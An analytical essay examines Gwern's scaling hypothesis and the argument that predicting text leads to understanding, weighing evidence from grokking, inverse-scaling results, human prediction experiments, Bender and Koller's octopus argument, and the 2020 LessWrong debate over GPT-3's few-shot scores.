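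Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks. They suggest it can occur wherever a search for solutions takes both error and complexity into account. Their result supports Gwern's reasoning about cost, but shows that the effect does not require a huge network.

Grokking experiments also differ from GPT-3's training in that they repeat a small dataset many times and vary the length of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking may matter to developers who are running out of text, since longer training could lead a model from memorising to understanding without new data. It is a large step from modular addition to language, but *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) provides some evidence for a link. It reports signs of grokking in a 7-billion-parameter language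 model that passed through its training text once. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) examines the role of size and treats the outcome as a competition between the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise, whereas Gwern's explanation was mainly about the space that each solution takes up.

### Were the examples picked from successes?

Gwern's list consists of systems that worked, so it cannot show how often scaling fails. Adding more published results would not fix this, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and companies usually pay for very large runs only after smaller ones have gone well.

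This objection is weaker against the individual studies. Djolonga and colleagues compared 39 models on 23 measures of robustness, and the Procgen experiments covered all 16 games. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models across a wide range of sizes and reported the whole trend. Gwern can also answer that he promised blessings only where there is enough data and compute. That condition fits the failures in the BigGAN and BiT papers well, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because someone can blame almost any failure on too little data. Testing the claim requires a way to determine in advance how much data and compute is enough. Scaling laws do this for language-model loss, but nothing comparable existed for most of the systems on his list.

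A more direct answer is to search for failures. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie and the other organisers awarded eleven third prizes but no grand or second prizes. In one winning task, the model is told to end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. This result is awkward for the view that scale replaces memorising with general rules, because larger models also memorise more text, and the memorised text can override an instruction.

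Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested versions of the PaLM language model with up to 540 billion parameters on the eleven tasks. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again, forming a U shape, and on four it kept falling. Wei's team suggested that medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled by a distracting task within the prompt, while the largest can ignore it.

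The reversals weaken the contest's results as evidence of permanent limits. They also show that an ability can get worse over a wide range of model sizes while the loss falls steadily. McKenzie and colleagues concluded in 2023 that trends in smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones than people had thought. Their conclusion applies to improving trends as well as worsening ones.

### Two blessings forecast in 2022

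Gwern's 2022 forecasts about altered images (adversarial examples) and continual learning are a better test of his argument than examples collected afterwards. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he predicted that researchers would confirm both as further blessings of scale.

He based the forecast about adversarial examples on a theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke published in 2021. If a model with p parameters very closely fits n noisy training examples of d dimensions each, its output must in places change at a rate of at least about √(nd/p) as the input changes. A smooth model, whose answers do not jump when someone alters a few pixels, therefore needs roughly n × d parameters. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, each with about 150,000 colour values at a common resolution, which gives roughly 190 billion parameters, compared with 928 million in BiT's largest network. The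 real requirement is probably lower, since natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow.

The theorem shows that small models cannot be smooth in this sense, but not that training will make a large model smooth, so Gwern's forecast went well beyond it. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. The type of network mattered more than its size, though deeper networks of the same type were slightly more robust. In 2025, Gwern called the forecast "not yet proven".

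In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws for networks that they trained to withstand attacks on small images. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under attack, and they projected that with further scaling accuracy would level off near 90%, about where human accuracy also levelled off. The same year, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger language models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had been trained to resist attacks. In both studies scale made this training more effective, whereas Gwern had predicted that scale would make defences unnecessary.

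The forecast about continual learning has a stronger basis. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned before. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained networks forgot less as the networks and their pretraining data grew. But in 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues found that forgetting increased with model size in language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, possibly because the larger models had more knowledge to lose. The support for the forecast is therefore less clear than Gwern's later note suggests.

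OpenAI Five, one of his main examples of scaling, is also a reason for caution. OpenAI trained it for ten months and changed the network or the game more than twenty times without restarting the training. It then trained a new copy from scratch on the final version, using about a fifth of the compute. The new copy won more than 98% of its games against the original, which had levelled off at a lower skill level.

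## The argument from predicting text to understanding it

The blessings of scale apply to many kinds of neural networks, so they don't explain why predicting text in particular should lead to intelligence. Gwern's explanation is the pretraining thesis, named after the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The thesis starts from the observation that people write about a world they understand. Their writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and what other people know and want, so a model that lacks this knowledge will sometimes predict the next word badly. Once the model has learned the simple patterns, it can reduce its loss further only by learning the difficult ones.

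Gwern concludes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model which predicts every text as well as a person must have learned the reasoning behind the text. Such a model could hold a conversation, take a test or teach mathematics as well as a person, and he asks how anyone could then say it doesn't understand.

The information theory behind the thesis is sound. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits a model's expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains because a writer could have continued in several ways. The second is the excess, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match exactly. Every pattern the model has missed therefore adds to its loss, though not necessarily enough for training to find the pattern.

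### From random bytes to human guesses

Gwern illustrates the thesis by following a model's loss, in bits per character, as training proceeds.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so all 256 possible bytes seem equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
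| About 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, and a few human-sounding sentences in a row |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for people |

Gwern warns in a footnote that the numbers are only illustrative, and that he based them on watching small networks that process text one character at a time. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an estimate that English has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, based on asking people to guess a text character by character. Gwern's figure for people is near the bottom of that range.

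The loss falls by less as a model learns harder things. In one of Gwern's examples, a model must choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about someone called Janelle. Guessing at random adds one bit to the loss compared with knowing the answer, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Gwern estimates that deeper errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after saying he is alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. He infers that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because they require most of what people call intelligence. He compares them to human decisions, since almost everybody can pick up a mug or climb the stairs, and people differ mainly in rare choices, a single one of which can ruin a life.

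Experiments with images provide some evidence for this. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict pictures piece by piece, then fine-tuned them to name the object in each picture. Larger models kept getting better at naming objects, even at sizes where prediction loss had almost stopped falling. So the last bits of prediction loss did contain useful information about what the pictures showed, although recognising objects is not reasoning. The paper's results for mathematics are less encouraging. Larger models solved more problems, but on problems harder than those in their training, they did only as well as their scores on familiar problems would suggest, so size did not improve their ability to generalise beyond that.

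### Gwern's doubts about reaching a low enough loss

Gwern calls the thesis logically impeccable, but he had never found it convincing. It reminded him of a magic trick, and of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument doesn't show that any model will reach that loss.

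He lists several ways it might not. Examples that teach reasoning could be so rare that training would need more text than exists. The network might have to be impossibly large, or the architecture might stop improving while its predictions were still poor. Or the model might keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts and phrases, without learning to reason.

GPT-3 changed his mind, and he now thought the method would have worked all along, probably even with the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, if anyone had paid for enough compute and data. GPT-3 is good evidence that useful abilities appear at a loss developers can reach. But it is far from an ideal predictor, so it can't show that the remaining abilities are also within reach.

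*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a simple task on which this kind of training fails. Several paths lead from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because each path has no branches after that. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it soon learns to follow a path but learns very little about how to choose one. When it has to produce the whole route itself, it picks the first step more or less at random. Two architectures failed in this way, which suggests that the training method was responsible.

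The models could learn the task when they wrote the route backwards from the goal, so whether prediction teaches the solution can depend on how the data present the problem. This helps the pretraining thesis somewhat, since people often write out their reasoning step by step. It also means a model can fail to learn a simple skill even when that skill would lower its loss.

### The loss formula and a mistake about its unit

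To estimate how much further the loss might fall, Gwern used the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3 models:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C is 3,640, so the formula gives a loss of 2.57 × 0.675, or 1.73. With 1,000 times as much compute, C is 3.64 million and the loss is 2.57 × 0.484, or 1.24. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.72 from any starting point.

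Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. This is a mistake, because his figure for GPT-2 is in bits and the formula gives nats. Kaplan and colleagues define their loss in nats, and Brown and colleagues present GPT-3's results as an extension of the same trend, though the caption to their graph gives no unit. Henighan and colleagues confirm that the unit is nats per token, listing the GPT-3 curve as (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^−0.048, which is Gwern's formula written differently.

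In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about a quarter. Perplexity fell by more, from 10 to about 5.7.

Even this comparison is rough, since the two losses were measured on different text. GPT-2's loss is for pages linked on Reddit, which made up only about a fifth of GPT-3's training mixture. Kaplan and colleagues found that switching to another kind of text adds a roughly constant amount to a model's loss, so the text may account for part of the difference.

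Brown and colleagues report two tests on which both GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a score. On Penn Tree Bank, a collection of older newspaper text, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a drop of only 16% in the loss. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, perplexity fell from 8.63 to 3.00, cutting the loss by about half. The contrast fits Gwern's view that a modest average improvement can hide a large one on words that depend on a whole paragraph. A substantial minority of LAMBADA was also in GPT-3's training data, although Brown and colleagues judged that this made very little difference.

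Correcting the unit doesn't weaken Gwern's argument much. He asked what another 30% reduction might bring if 50% had already brought so much. With the right unit, the reductions are 25% from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 28% for the next thousandfold increase in compute, so the next step would be slightly larger than the last. But the projection extends far beyond anything OpenAI had measured, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such curves as local empirical models, because different experiments produce different slopes. Gwern himself expected the curve to run into harder diminishing returns eventually.

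### How much compute would match a person?

Gwern's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute depends on the same formula and on his guess that GPT-3's error was twice a human's, which puts the human loss at 0.86. Because the formula's exponent is so small, raising that loss by just 10% cuts the compute estimate by a factor of about seven.

| Assumed human loss, nats per token | Reason for choosing it | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 |
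|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Half of GPT-3's loss, as Gwern assumed | 2.2 million times |
| 1.00 | A round number close to Gwern's | 95,000 times |
| 1.04 | Half of GPT-3's perplexity | 42,000 times |
| 2.09 | Gwern's 0.7 bits per character, at 4.3 characters per token | About one fiftieth |

Halving the perplexity may be closer to what Gwern's evidence supports, because the human scores he found were perplexities. In the footnote he calls 1.73 a perplexity, although it is a loss.

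The last row shows a contradiction in the essay. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, which is better than the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. His other human figure, 0.86 nats per token, comes to 0.29 bits per character, less than half the lowest value in Shannon's range.

Direct measurements also put GPT-3 close to 0.7 bits per character. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, lists GPT-3 at 0.624 bits per byte on a collection of web pages and 0.802 on a collection of books. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character. The web result may be too favourable because GPT-3 had trained on similar pages, and Shannon's subjects were guessing a different text. Still, GPT-3 had roughly reached human level by one of the essay's two human standards, though it would have needed two million times as much compute to meet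 the other.

Gwern had very little to base his guess on. For the One Billion Word benchmark, a large collection of shuffled sentences, he found a human perplexity of 12, which he described as highly extrapolated. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, explain where this figure came from and reject it. In a 2017 study, people rated sentences from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). The researchers fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexities of the small language models of the time, then extended it far beyond those models to the rating that human writing received. Nobody had measured how well people predict words. For LAMBADA, OpenAI had published a human perplexity of 1 to 2 without giving a source.

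All the estimates in the table also assume that the loss can fall towards zero. If the formula included a floor, any target below it would be unreachable. Henighan and colleagues could fit floors for images and video but had no meaningful estimate for language, even with GPT-3's results.

### People and models at the same guessing game

Shlegeris and colleagues tested how well people predict text, using OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In one experiment, 60 people guessed each token of a passage in turn, seeing the right answer before the next guess. They were correct 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, and seven people who each made over 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap was much smaller on tokens that were whole words, so some of the difficulty may have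 come from the way models split text into odd fragments.

Nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, as a model does. So in another experiment, 54 people saw two possible continuations at a time, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be real. Shlegeris and colleagues used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate a human perplexity, which was worse than that of small GPT-2 models. This result is less secure because it rests on only 120 positions in the text, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people may be bad at giving probabilities. Even so, both experiments suggest that models overtook people at predicting web text before GPT-3.

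That is a serious problem for a simple version of the pretraining thesis, because few people would say that GPT-2 understood what it wrote as well as a person does. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Knowing how common each name or phrase is helps a great deal with prediction.

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute language models' advantage over people at predicting text mainly to memory. A reader can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" only if they know where he was born. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, whereas a typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million by age 12. Models can also recall the exact wording of a passage from thousands of words earlier.

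Studies of reading times support this explanation. People read predictable words faster, and in early studies, models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting how long people spent on each word. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the relationship reversed. The more powerful models predicted words too well to match human reading times, and the mismatch was especially large for proper names. Oh and Linzen say this evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model's lead over people in average loss is a poor measure of its reasoning.

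Gwern asked about a model that predicts as well as a person on every string, which is much harder than doing so on average. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a crucial deduction, and the model gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand. The model loses about 10 bits on that token, but this adds only 0.00001 bits per token to its average loss, compared with GPT-3's average loss of about 2.5. Remembering names slightly better would more than make up for it. A model can therefore predict better than people on average while making mistakes that no attentive person would make, and its average loss won't reveal them.

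The same arithmetic is a problem for the thesis. If reasoning contributes so little to the loss, training puts little pressure on the model to learn it until the model has learned almost everything else. Developers also can't tell from the loss whether the model has learned to reason, so they have to test particular abilities instead.

Average loss does predict average ability fairly well. In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty public models and found that their average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as their bits per character fell on recent text of a relevant kind. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* offers a mathematical explanation. In its model of language, each piece of text draws on a random combination of skills, and making a network about ten times larger should let it combine twice as many skills equally well. But the derivation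 assumes that a model's excess loss closely tracks its mistakes on questions about the text. That assumption is very close to what supporters of the pretraining thesis need to prove, and the evidence on memory gives some reason to doubt it.

### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, object that no amount of text can teach a model what the text means. They were writing about earlier models such as GPT-2, but their paper came out soon after the GPT-3 paper. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, Bender and Koller's paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won an award at the conference where it appeared.

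Bender and Koller distinguish form, the visible or audible signs of a language, from meaning, the relation between those signs and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate. They define understanding as working out that intention from an expression. They argue that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data contain only one side of the relation.

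Bender and Koller's best-known example is a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus becomes so good at predicting the replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can offer only vague praise because it has never come across coconuts or rope. When a bear attacks her and she asks for help making a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

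Bender and Koller's argument differs from John Searle's older Chinese room argument, in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Searle assumed the answers were perfect and still denied that the person understood Chinese, whereas Bender and Koller predict that the answers will eventually go wrong. They could therefore agree with Gwern that perfect prediction in every new situation would take more than copying patterns, but they disagree with him about whether a model can achieve such prediction by training on text.

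Bender and Koller argue that even a huge amount of text would not be enough, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. They assume that the only alternative to understanding is memorising. A model might instead learn rules about how people, sticks and bears behave in stories, and these rules could be as general as the procedure for addition.

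One experiment shows that a model can learn about something it is never shown. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. However, a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, while text leaves out much of the world it describes. Bender and Koller could also argue that the network had learned the structure of the game's notation, with no connection to a real board.

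Bender and Koller make several concessions. In one of their thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that it could not learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could get some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. GPT-3 makes that condition less convincing, because it could correctly continue a list of questions and answers even though nobody had labelled the questions and answers in its training text.

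Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. That answer preserves their definition of meaning but makes it less important in practice. The more tasks a model can do without understanding in this sense, the less anyone can infer about its abilities from its lack of understanding.

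Developers train later models on more than text, including images, human feedback and the results of running code. Bender and Koller allow that meaning could come from such data, so these models' successes don't show how much they could have learned from text alone.

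## Did GPT-3 show a new ability or a familiar trend?

Readers could not tell from the loss what GPT-3 had learned, so much of the argument in 2020 was about its few-shot scores. They disagreed about whether a model that does better after seeing examples has learned anything from them, and about whether the largest model could do things that smaller ones could not. The longest exchange took place on LessWrong, under nostalgebraist's post "GPT-3: a disappointing paper".

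### The case for disappointment

nostalgebraist was an enthusiast for GPT-2 who had fine-tuned it on at least eleven collections of text. As nostalgebraist saw it, GPT-2 was a real advance because it showed the power of large transformers when few people knew about it. By 2020 everybody knew, and other groups had already built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. He thought any of those deserved the name GPT-3 as much as OpenAI's model did.

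He also saw little sign of learning in the few-shot results. OpenAI had plotted scores against model size many times, but he found only two graphs that plotted them against the number of examples. One covered SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. Scores rose with the first example and then, as he read the graph, stayed nearly flat, though Brown and colleagues described the curve as a steady improvement. The second graph, which he missed on first reading, shows models learning to remove stray symbols from words. He found it more impressive, but thought it had little to do with understanding language.

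With 32 examples per task in its prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. In nostalgebraist's experience, spending a few days preparing a dataset for fine-tuning gave better results than anything he could do without one. Few-shot prompting avoided that work, but it needed a far larger model and usually gave worse results.

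His favorite experiment took up very little of the paper. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), and asked it to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded in all six attempts. Earlier models had struggled with this kind of task, which linguists use to study children, and he could not understand why OpenAI had tried only six.

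### Kokotajlo's and dxu's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same design would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. nostalgebraist largely accepted this description, calling the result confirmation of a "familiar, though previously untested, prediction", but they disagreed about how much the confirmation mattered. Kokotajlo had the stronger argument, since a trend that holds for another factor of 100 is informative even if people expected it to hold. Gwern, in a much angrier reply, dismissed nostalgebraist's post as the work of a fussy peer reviewer.

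A commenter called dxu argued in more detail, accusing nostalgebraist of confusing how useful a result is with how much it reveals. dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected better scores on most tasks, but fine-tuning to still do much better. dxu considered this little more than a prediction that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree.

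nostalgebraist then turned to the graphs at the end of OpenAI's paper, which show every task separately. On many tasks, he argued, the few-shot curve had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, with a gap to fine-tuned models that looked unlikely to close. On others the scores jumped about so much that the benefit of further scaling could be large or close to zero. He accepted that the trend was more encouraging for some tasks, including translation and several tests of common sense.

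dxu pointed out that a flat curve has two possible explanations. The design may be unsuited to the task, or the model may still be too small, in which case performance could rise suddenly at a larger size, like a phase change in physics. He listed eight tasks on which he thought this had already happened, among them arithmetic, unscrambling words and several tests of reading and inference. nostalgebraist at first found this a fair point. He looked at the graphs again and decided that most of the supposed jumps were noise.

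### What the disputed curves show

The scores settle part of this disagreement. The table gives few-shot accuracy, in per cent, for the four largest models on five of the tasks the two men discussed. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In CB and RTE, the model judges whether one statement follows from another. PIQA tests everyday knowledge of physical objects, and OpenBookQA consists of school science questions.

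| Task | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 91.0 |
| CB | 67.9 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 96.9 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 92.5 |
| PIQA | 75.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 55.6 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 |

On BoolQ, dxu described the curve accurately. Three nearly equal scores are followed by a rise of 7.3 points. The development set has 3,270 questions, so chance in which questions were included should move a score by only about 0.8 points, which is too little for nostalgebraist's explanation to hold here.

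It works better for CB, whose development set has only 56 questions. The jump from 66.1% to 82.1% is nine more correct answers, about twice the typical chance variation in such a difference. A model with 1.3 billion parameters had scored 69.6%, higher than the next three larger models. On OpenAI's separate test set, GPT-3 scored 75.6%.

dxu claimed that RTE scores improved very regularly beyond 2.7 billion parameters, but the next larger model did worse, scoring no better than chance. The largest model's lead is probably real, since it is about three times the variation expected by chance. dxu was also right about the third round of ANLI, another inference test. nostalgebraist had listed ANLI among the flat curves. But Brown and colleagues report that in that round the smaller models stayed around chance, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result, with noise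 they estimate at 1.2 points.

PIQA and OpenBookQA were on nostalgebraist's list of curves that were levelling off. Scores on both were still rising, though slowly relative to the increase in model size. On PIQA, going from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters added 2.1 points, and going from 13 to 175 billion added only 2.4. But GPT-3 had already overtaken the best fine-tuned model on PIQA, so it was a poor example of a gap that would never close. OpenBookQA was a better example, because at 4.6 points for each thirteenfold increase in size, GPT-3 would need nearly five more such increases to match the best fine-tuned model.

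The uneven spacing of OpenAI's model sizes also weakens every claim about a jump at the largest size. Each model is less than three times as large as the one before it, except the last, which is more than thirteen times as large. Even an ability that grew at the same rate with every doubling would seem to leap at the end, because nearly four doublings separate the last two models. OpenAI had no model between them, such as one with 50 billion parameters, that could have shown whether the rise was sudden.

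### Could fifty sums teach addition?

The most striking jump was in arithmetic. With fifty solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit problems and 9% to 10% on five-digit problems. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only half the two-digit problems and less than 10% of the other arithmetic problems.

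nostalgebraist did not think that this demonstrated few-shot learning. If GPT-3 had worked out ordinary arithmetic from its training text, he argued, it should not need examples to tell it that a plus sign has its usual meaning. If instead it could pick up any formal system from examples, the examples would matter, but that would be a remarkable general ability to find in a language model, and he doubted that it existed. Either way, he could not see what the fiftieth sum conveyed that the first forty-nine had not.

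OpenAI's other scores support his argument for easy sums, but less well for harder ones. With one example, GPT-3 scored 99.6% on two-digit addition, so going from one example to fifty added almost nothing. On four-digit addition it scored 4% with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with fifty, though a single example should have made the task clear. One possible reason, which fits an argument he made later, is that a language model predicts what a particular writer would put next, including that writer's mistakes, and a long list of correct answers is evidence that the writer is careful.

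Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. They found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggested to them that it was attempting the calculation. The low counts are good evidence against a memorised table of three-digit sums. The carrying errors are weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

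GPT-3's success with numbers is more surprising because it splits them into tokens irregularly, so two numbers of the same length may be divided into pieces of different sizes. In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist admitted that he would have had a hard time working out such a numeral system himself. He added that the same scheme had looked horribly limiting for words, but GPT had handled those very well.

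To separate his two explanations, he proposed giving the model a "fake arithmetic", in which familiar symbols have new meanings, and seeing whether it does nearly as well as on real arithmetic. dxu objected that many people would fail this test too, since IQ tests use similar puzzles. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran a related experiment, asking GPT-4 and other models to add numbers in unfamiliar bases, such as base 9. GPT-4 did far better than chance but much worse than in base 10, and examples in the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models had learned something more general than ordinary sums, but they relied heavily on what was common in their training text.

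In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and the other finding its last digit exactly. The model neither looked up a complete answer nor used the procedure taught in schools, although it described carrying the one when asked how it had done the sum. Nobody has shown that GPT-3 added in the same way, but the finding suggests that the choice between memorising and calculating is too simple.

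GPT-3's results on scrambled words are better evidence of learning from the prompt. One task inserts a random symbol between the letters of a word, turning "succession" into something like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 restored 8% of such words with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Text of this kind is rare, so the model probably hadn't learned the task in training, though Brown and colleagues could not rule it out. But no model could recover words spelled backwards, however many examples the prompt included. GPT-3 scored under 0.5% on that task, although most people would consider its rule the simplest of the set.

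### Alexander's post and the idea of developmental stages

The dispute reached a wider audience on 10 June 2020, when Scott Alexander compared Gwern's and nostalgebraist's views of GPT-3 in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* on Slate Star Codex. Alexander trusted both men on AI and admired their work with GPT-2. Gwern had used it to write poetry, compose music and play some chess, and nostalgebraist had built his Tumblr bot with it. Alexander wrote that they disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 implied, and that he did not know enough to decide between them.

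Gwern and nostalgebraist agreed that benchmarks were a poor guide. Gwern (2020) urged readers to look at samples of GPT-3's writing, because standard graphs don't show the variety of what it can do. He also suggested measuring progress by how many samples he had to read to find a good one. With the largest GPT-2, he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he kept, but with GPT-3 he read about five, and sometimes only three. nostalgebraist later objected that this ratio measures how often a model fails but not how. In one GPT-3 sample he examined, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore is killed and then appears alive in the hospital wing, before the text abruptly becomes a film review. He thought larger models went longer between such failures, but that the failures were just as senseless.

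In July, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer orthonormal drew a more dramatic conclusion in "Developmental Stages of GPTs". He compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 and suspected that networks go through something like a child's stages of development as they get larger. He reasoned that if a moderate number of stages led to an AI that could transform the world, and no other kind of structure was needed, some later GPT would be that AI. He was very unsure how many more versions that would take.

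In OpenAI's autumn paper on scaling, Henighan and colleagues give a small example of such stages. They asked models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave the right answers almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because a child passes through stages in a single life, while OpenAI trained each network separately from the beginning. One question about presidents also cannot show that a model has gained a general understanding of order.

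### What nostalgebraist kept and what he withdrew

nostalgebraist set out the opposite view at length in November 2021, signing himself nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He argued that people expect intelligence to arrive in jumps because children's understanding seems to, but that language models improve a little at everything. The loss function penalises very bad predictions heavily, so training uses extra capacity to repair a model's worst weaknesses first. A small model should therefore become passable at most things early, and further growth should mainly make its successes more reliable. His own experience fitted this. He had moved his Tumblr bot from 774 million parameters up to 6.1 billion in three steps, and hardly noticed any of them.

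He knew of one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic. Before publishing, he added a note about BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests he hadn't known about when he wrote the draft. Its organisers had presented two tasks on which scores rose smoothly and two on which they rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters.

The more lasting part of the essay is about measurement. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end. Training a model only to predict text gives it no comparable reward for doing a task as well as it can. nost argued that prompting therefore underestimates what models can do, and also exaggerates how much they gain from scale, since larger models are better at inferring the intended task from the prompt. He preferred to train a model briefly on the task and then test it. When prompted, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large on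 most tasks. He wrote that either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores showed, or having 500 times as many parameters had helped very little.

He first wrote that nobody knew which was true, then corrected himself. In March 2021, other researchers had described a way to tune the prompt automatically that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

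He argued that GPT-3 could not have learned French from a hundred sentences, so it must have known French already. A blogger called janus looked at GPT-3's failed translations when it was given no examples, and found that it had often started a new line or written more French instead of translating. Examples helped mainly by making the request clear, and a better-worded instruction could do the same. There was a similar effect on BoolQ, where GPT-3 scored 60.5% with no examples, worse than the 13-billion-parameter model, and 76.7% with one.

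nostalgebraist later reviewed his original post on LessWrong. He still endorsed most of it, especially the complaint that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused people. He thought OpenAI had spent too much effort showing that its model could match BERT and too little looking for things no earlier model could do.

He withdrew his complaint about GPT-3's name and his remark that the paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted that he had been too sure of this and that the claim was more contested than he had realised. His biggest misjudgement was about OpenAI's intentions. He had assumed that few-shot prompting was only a way of studying the model, so the API took him by surprise.

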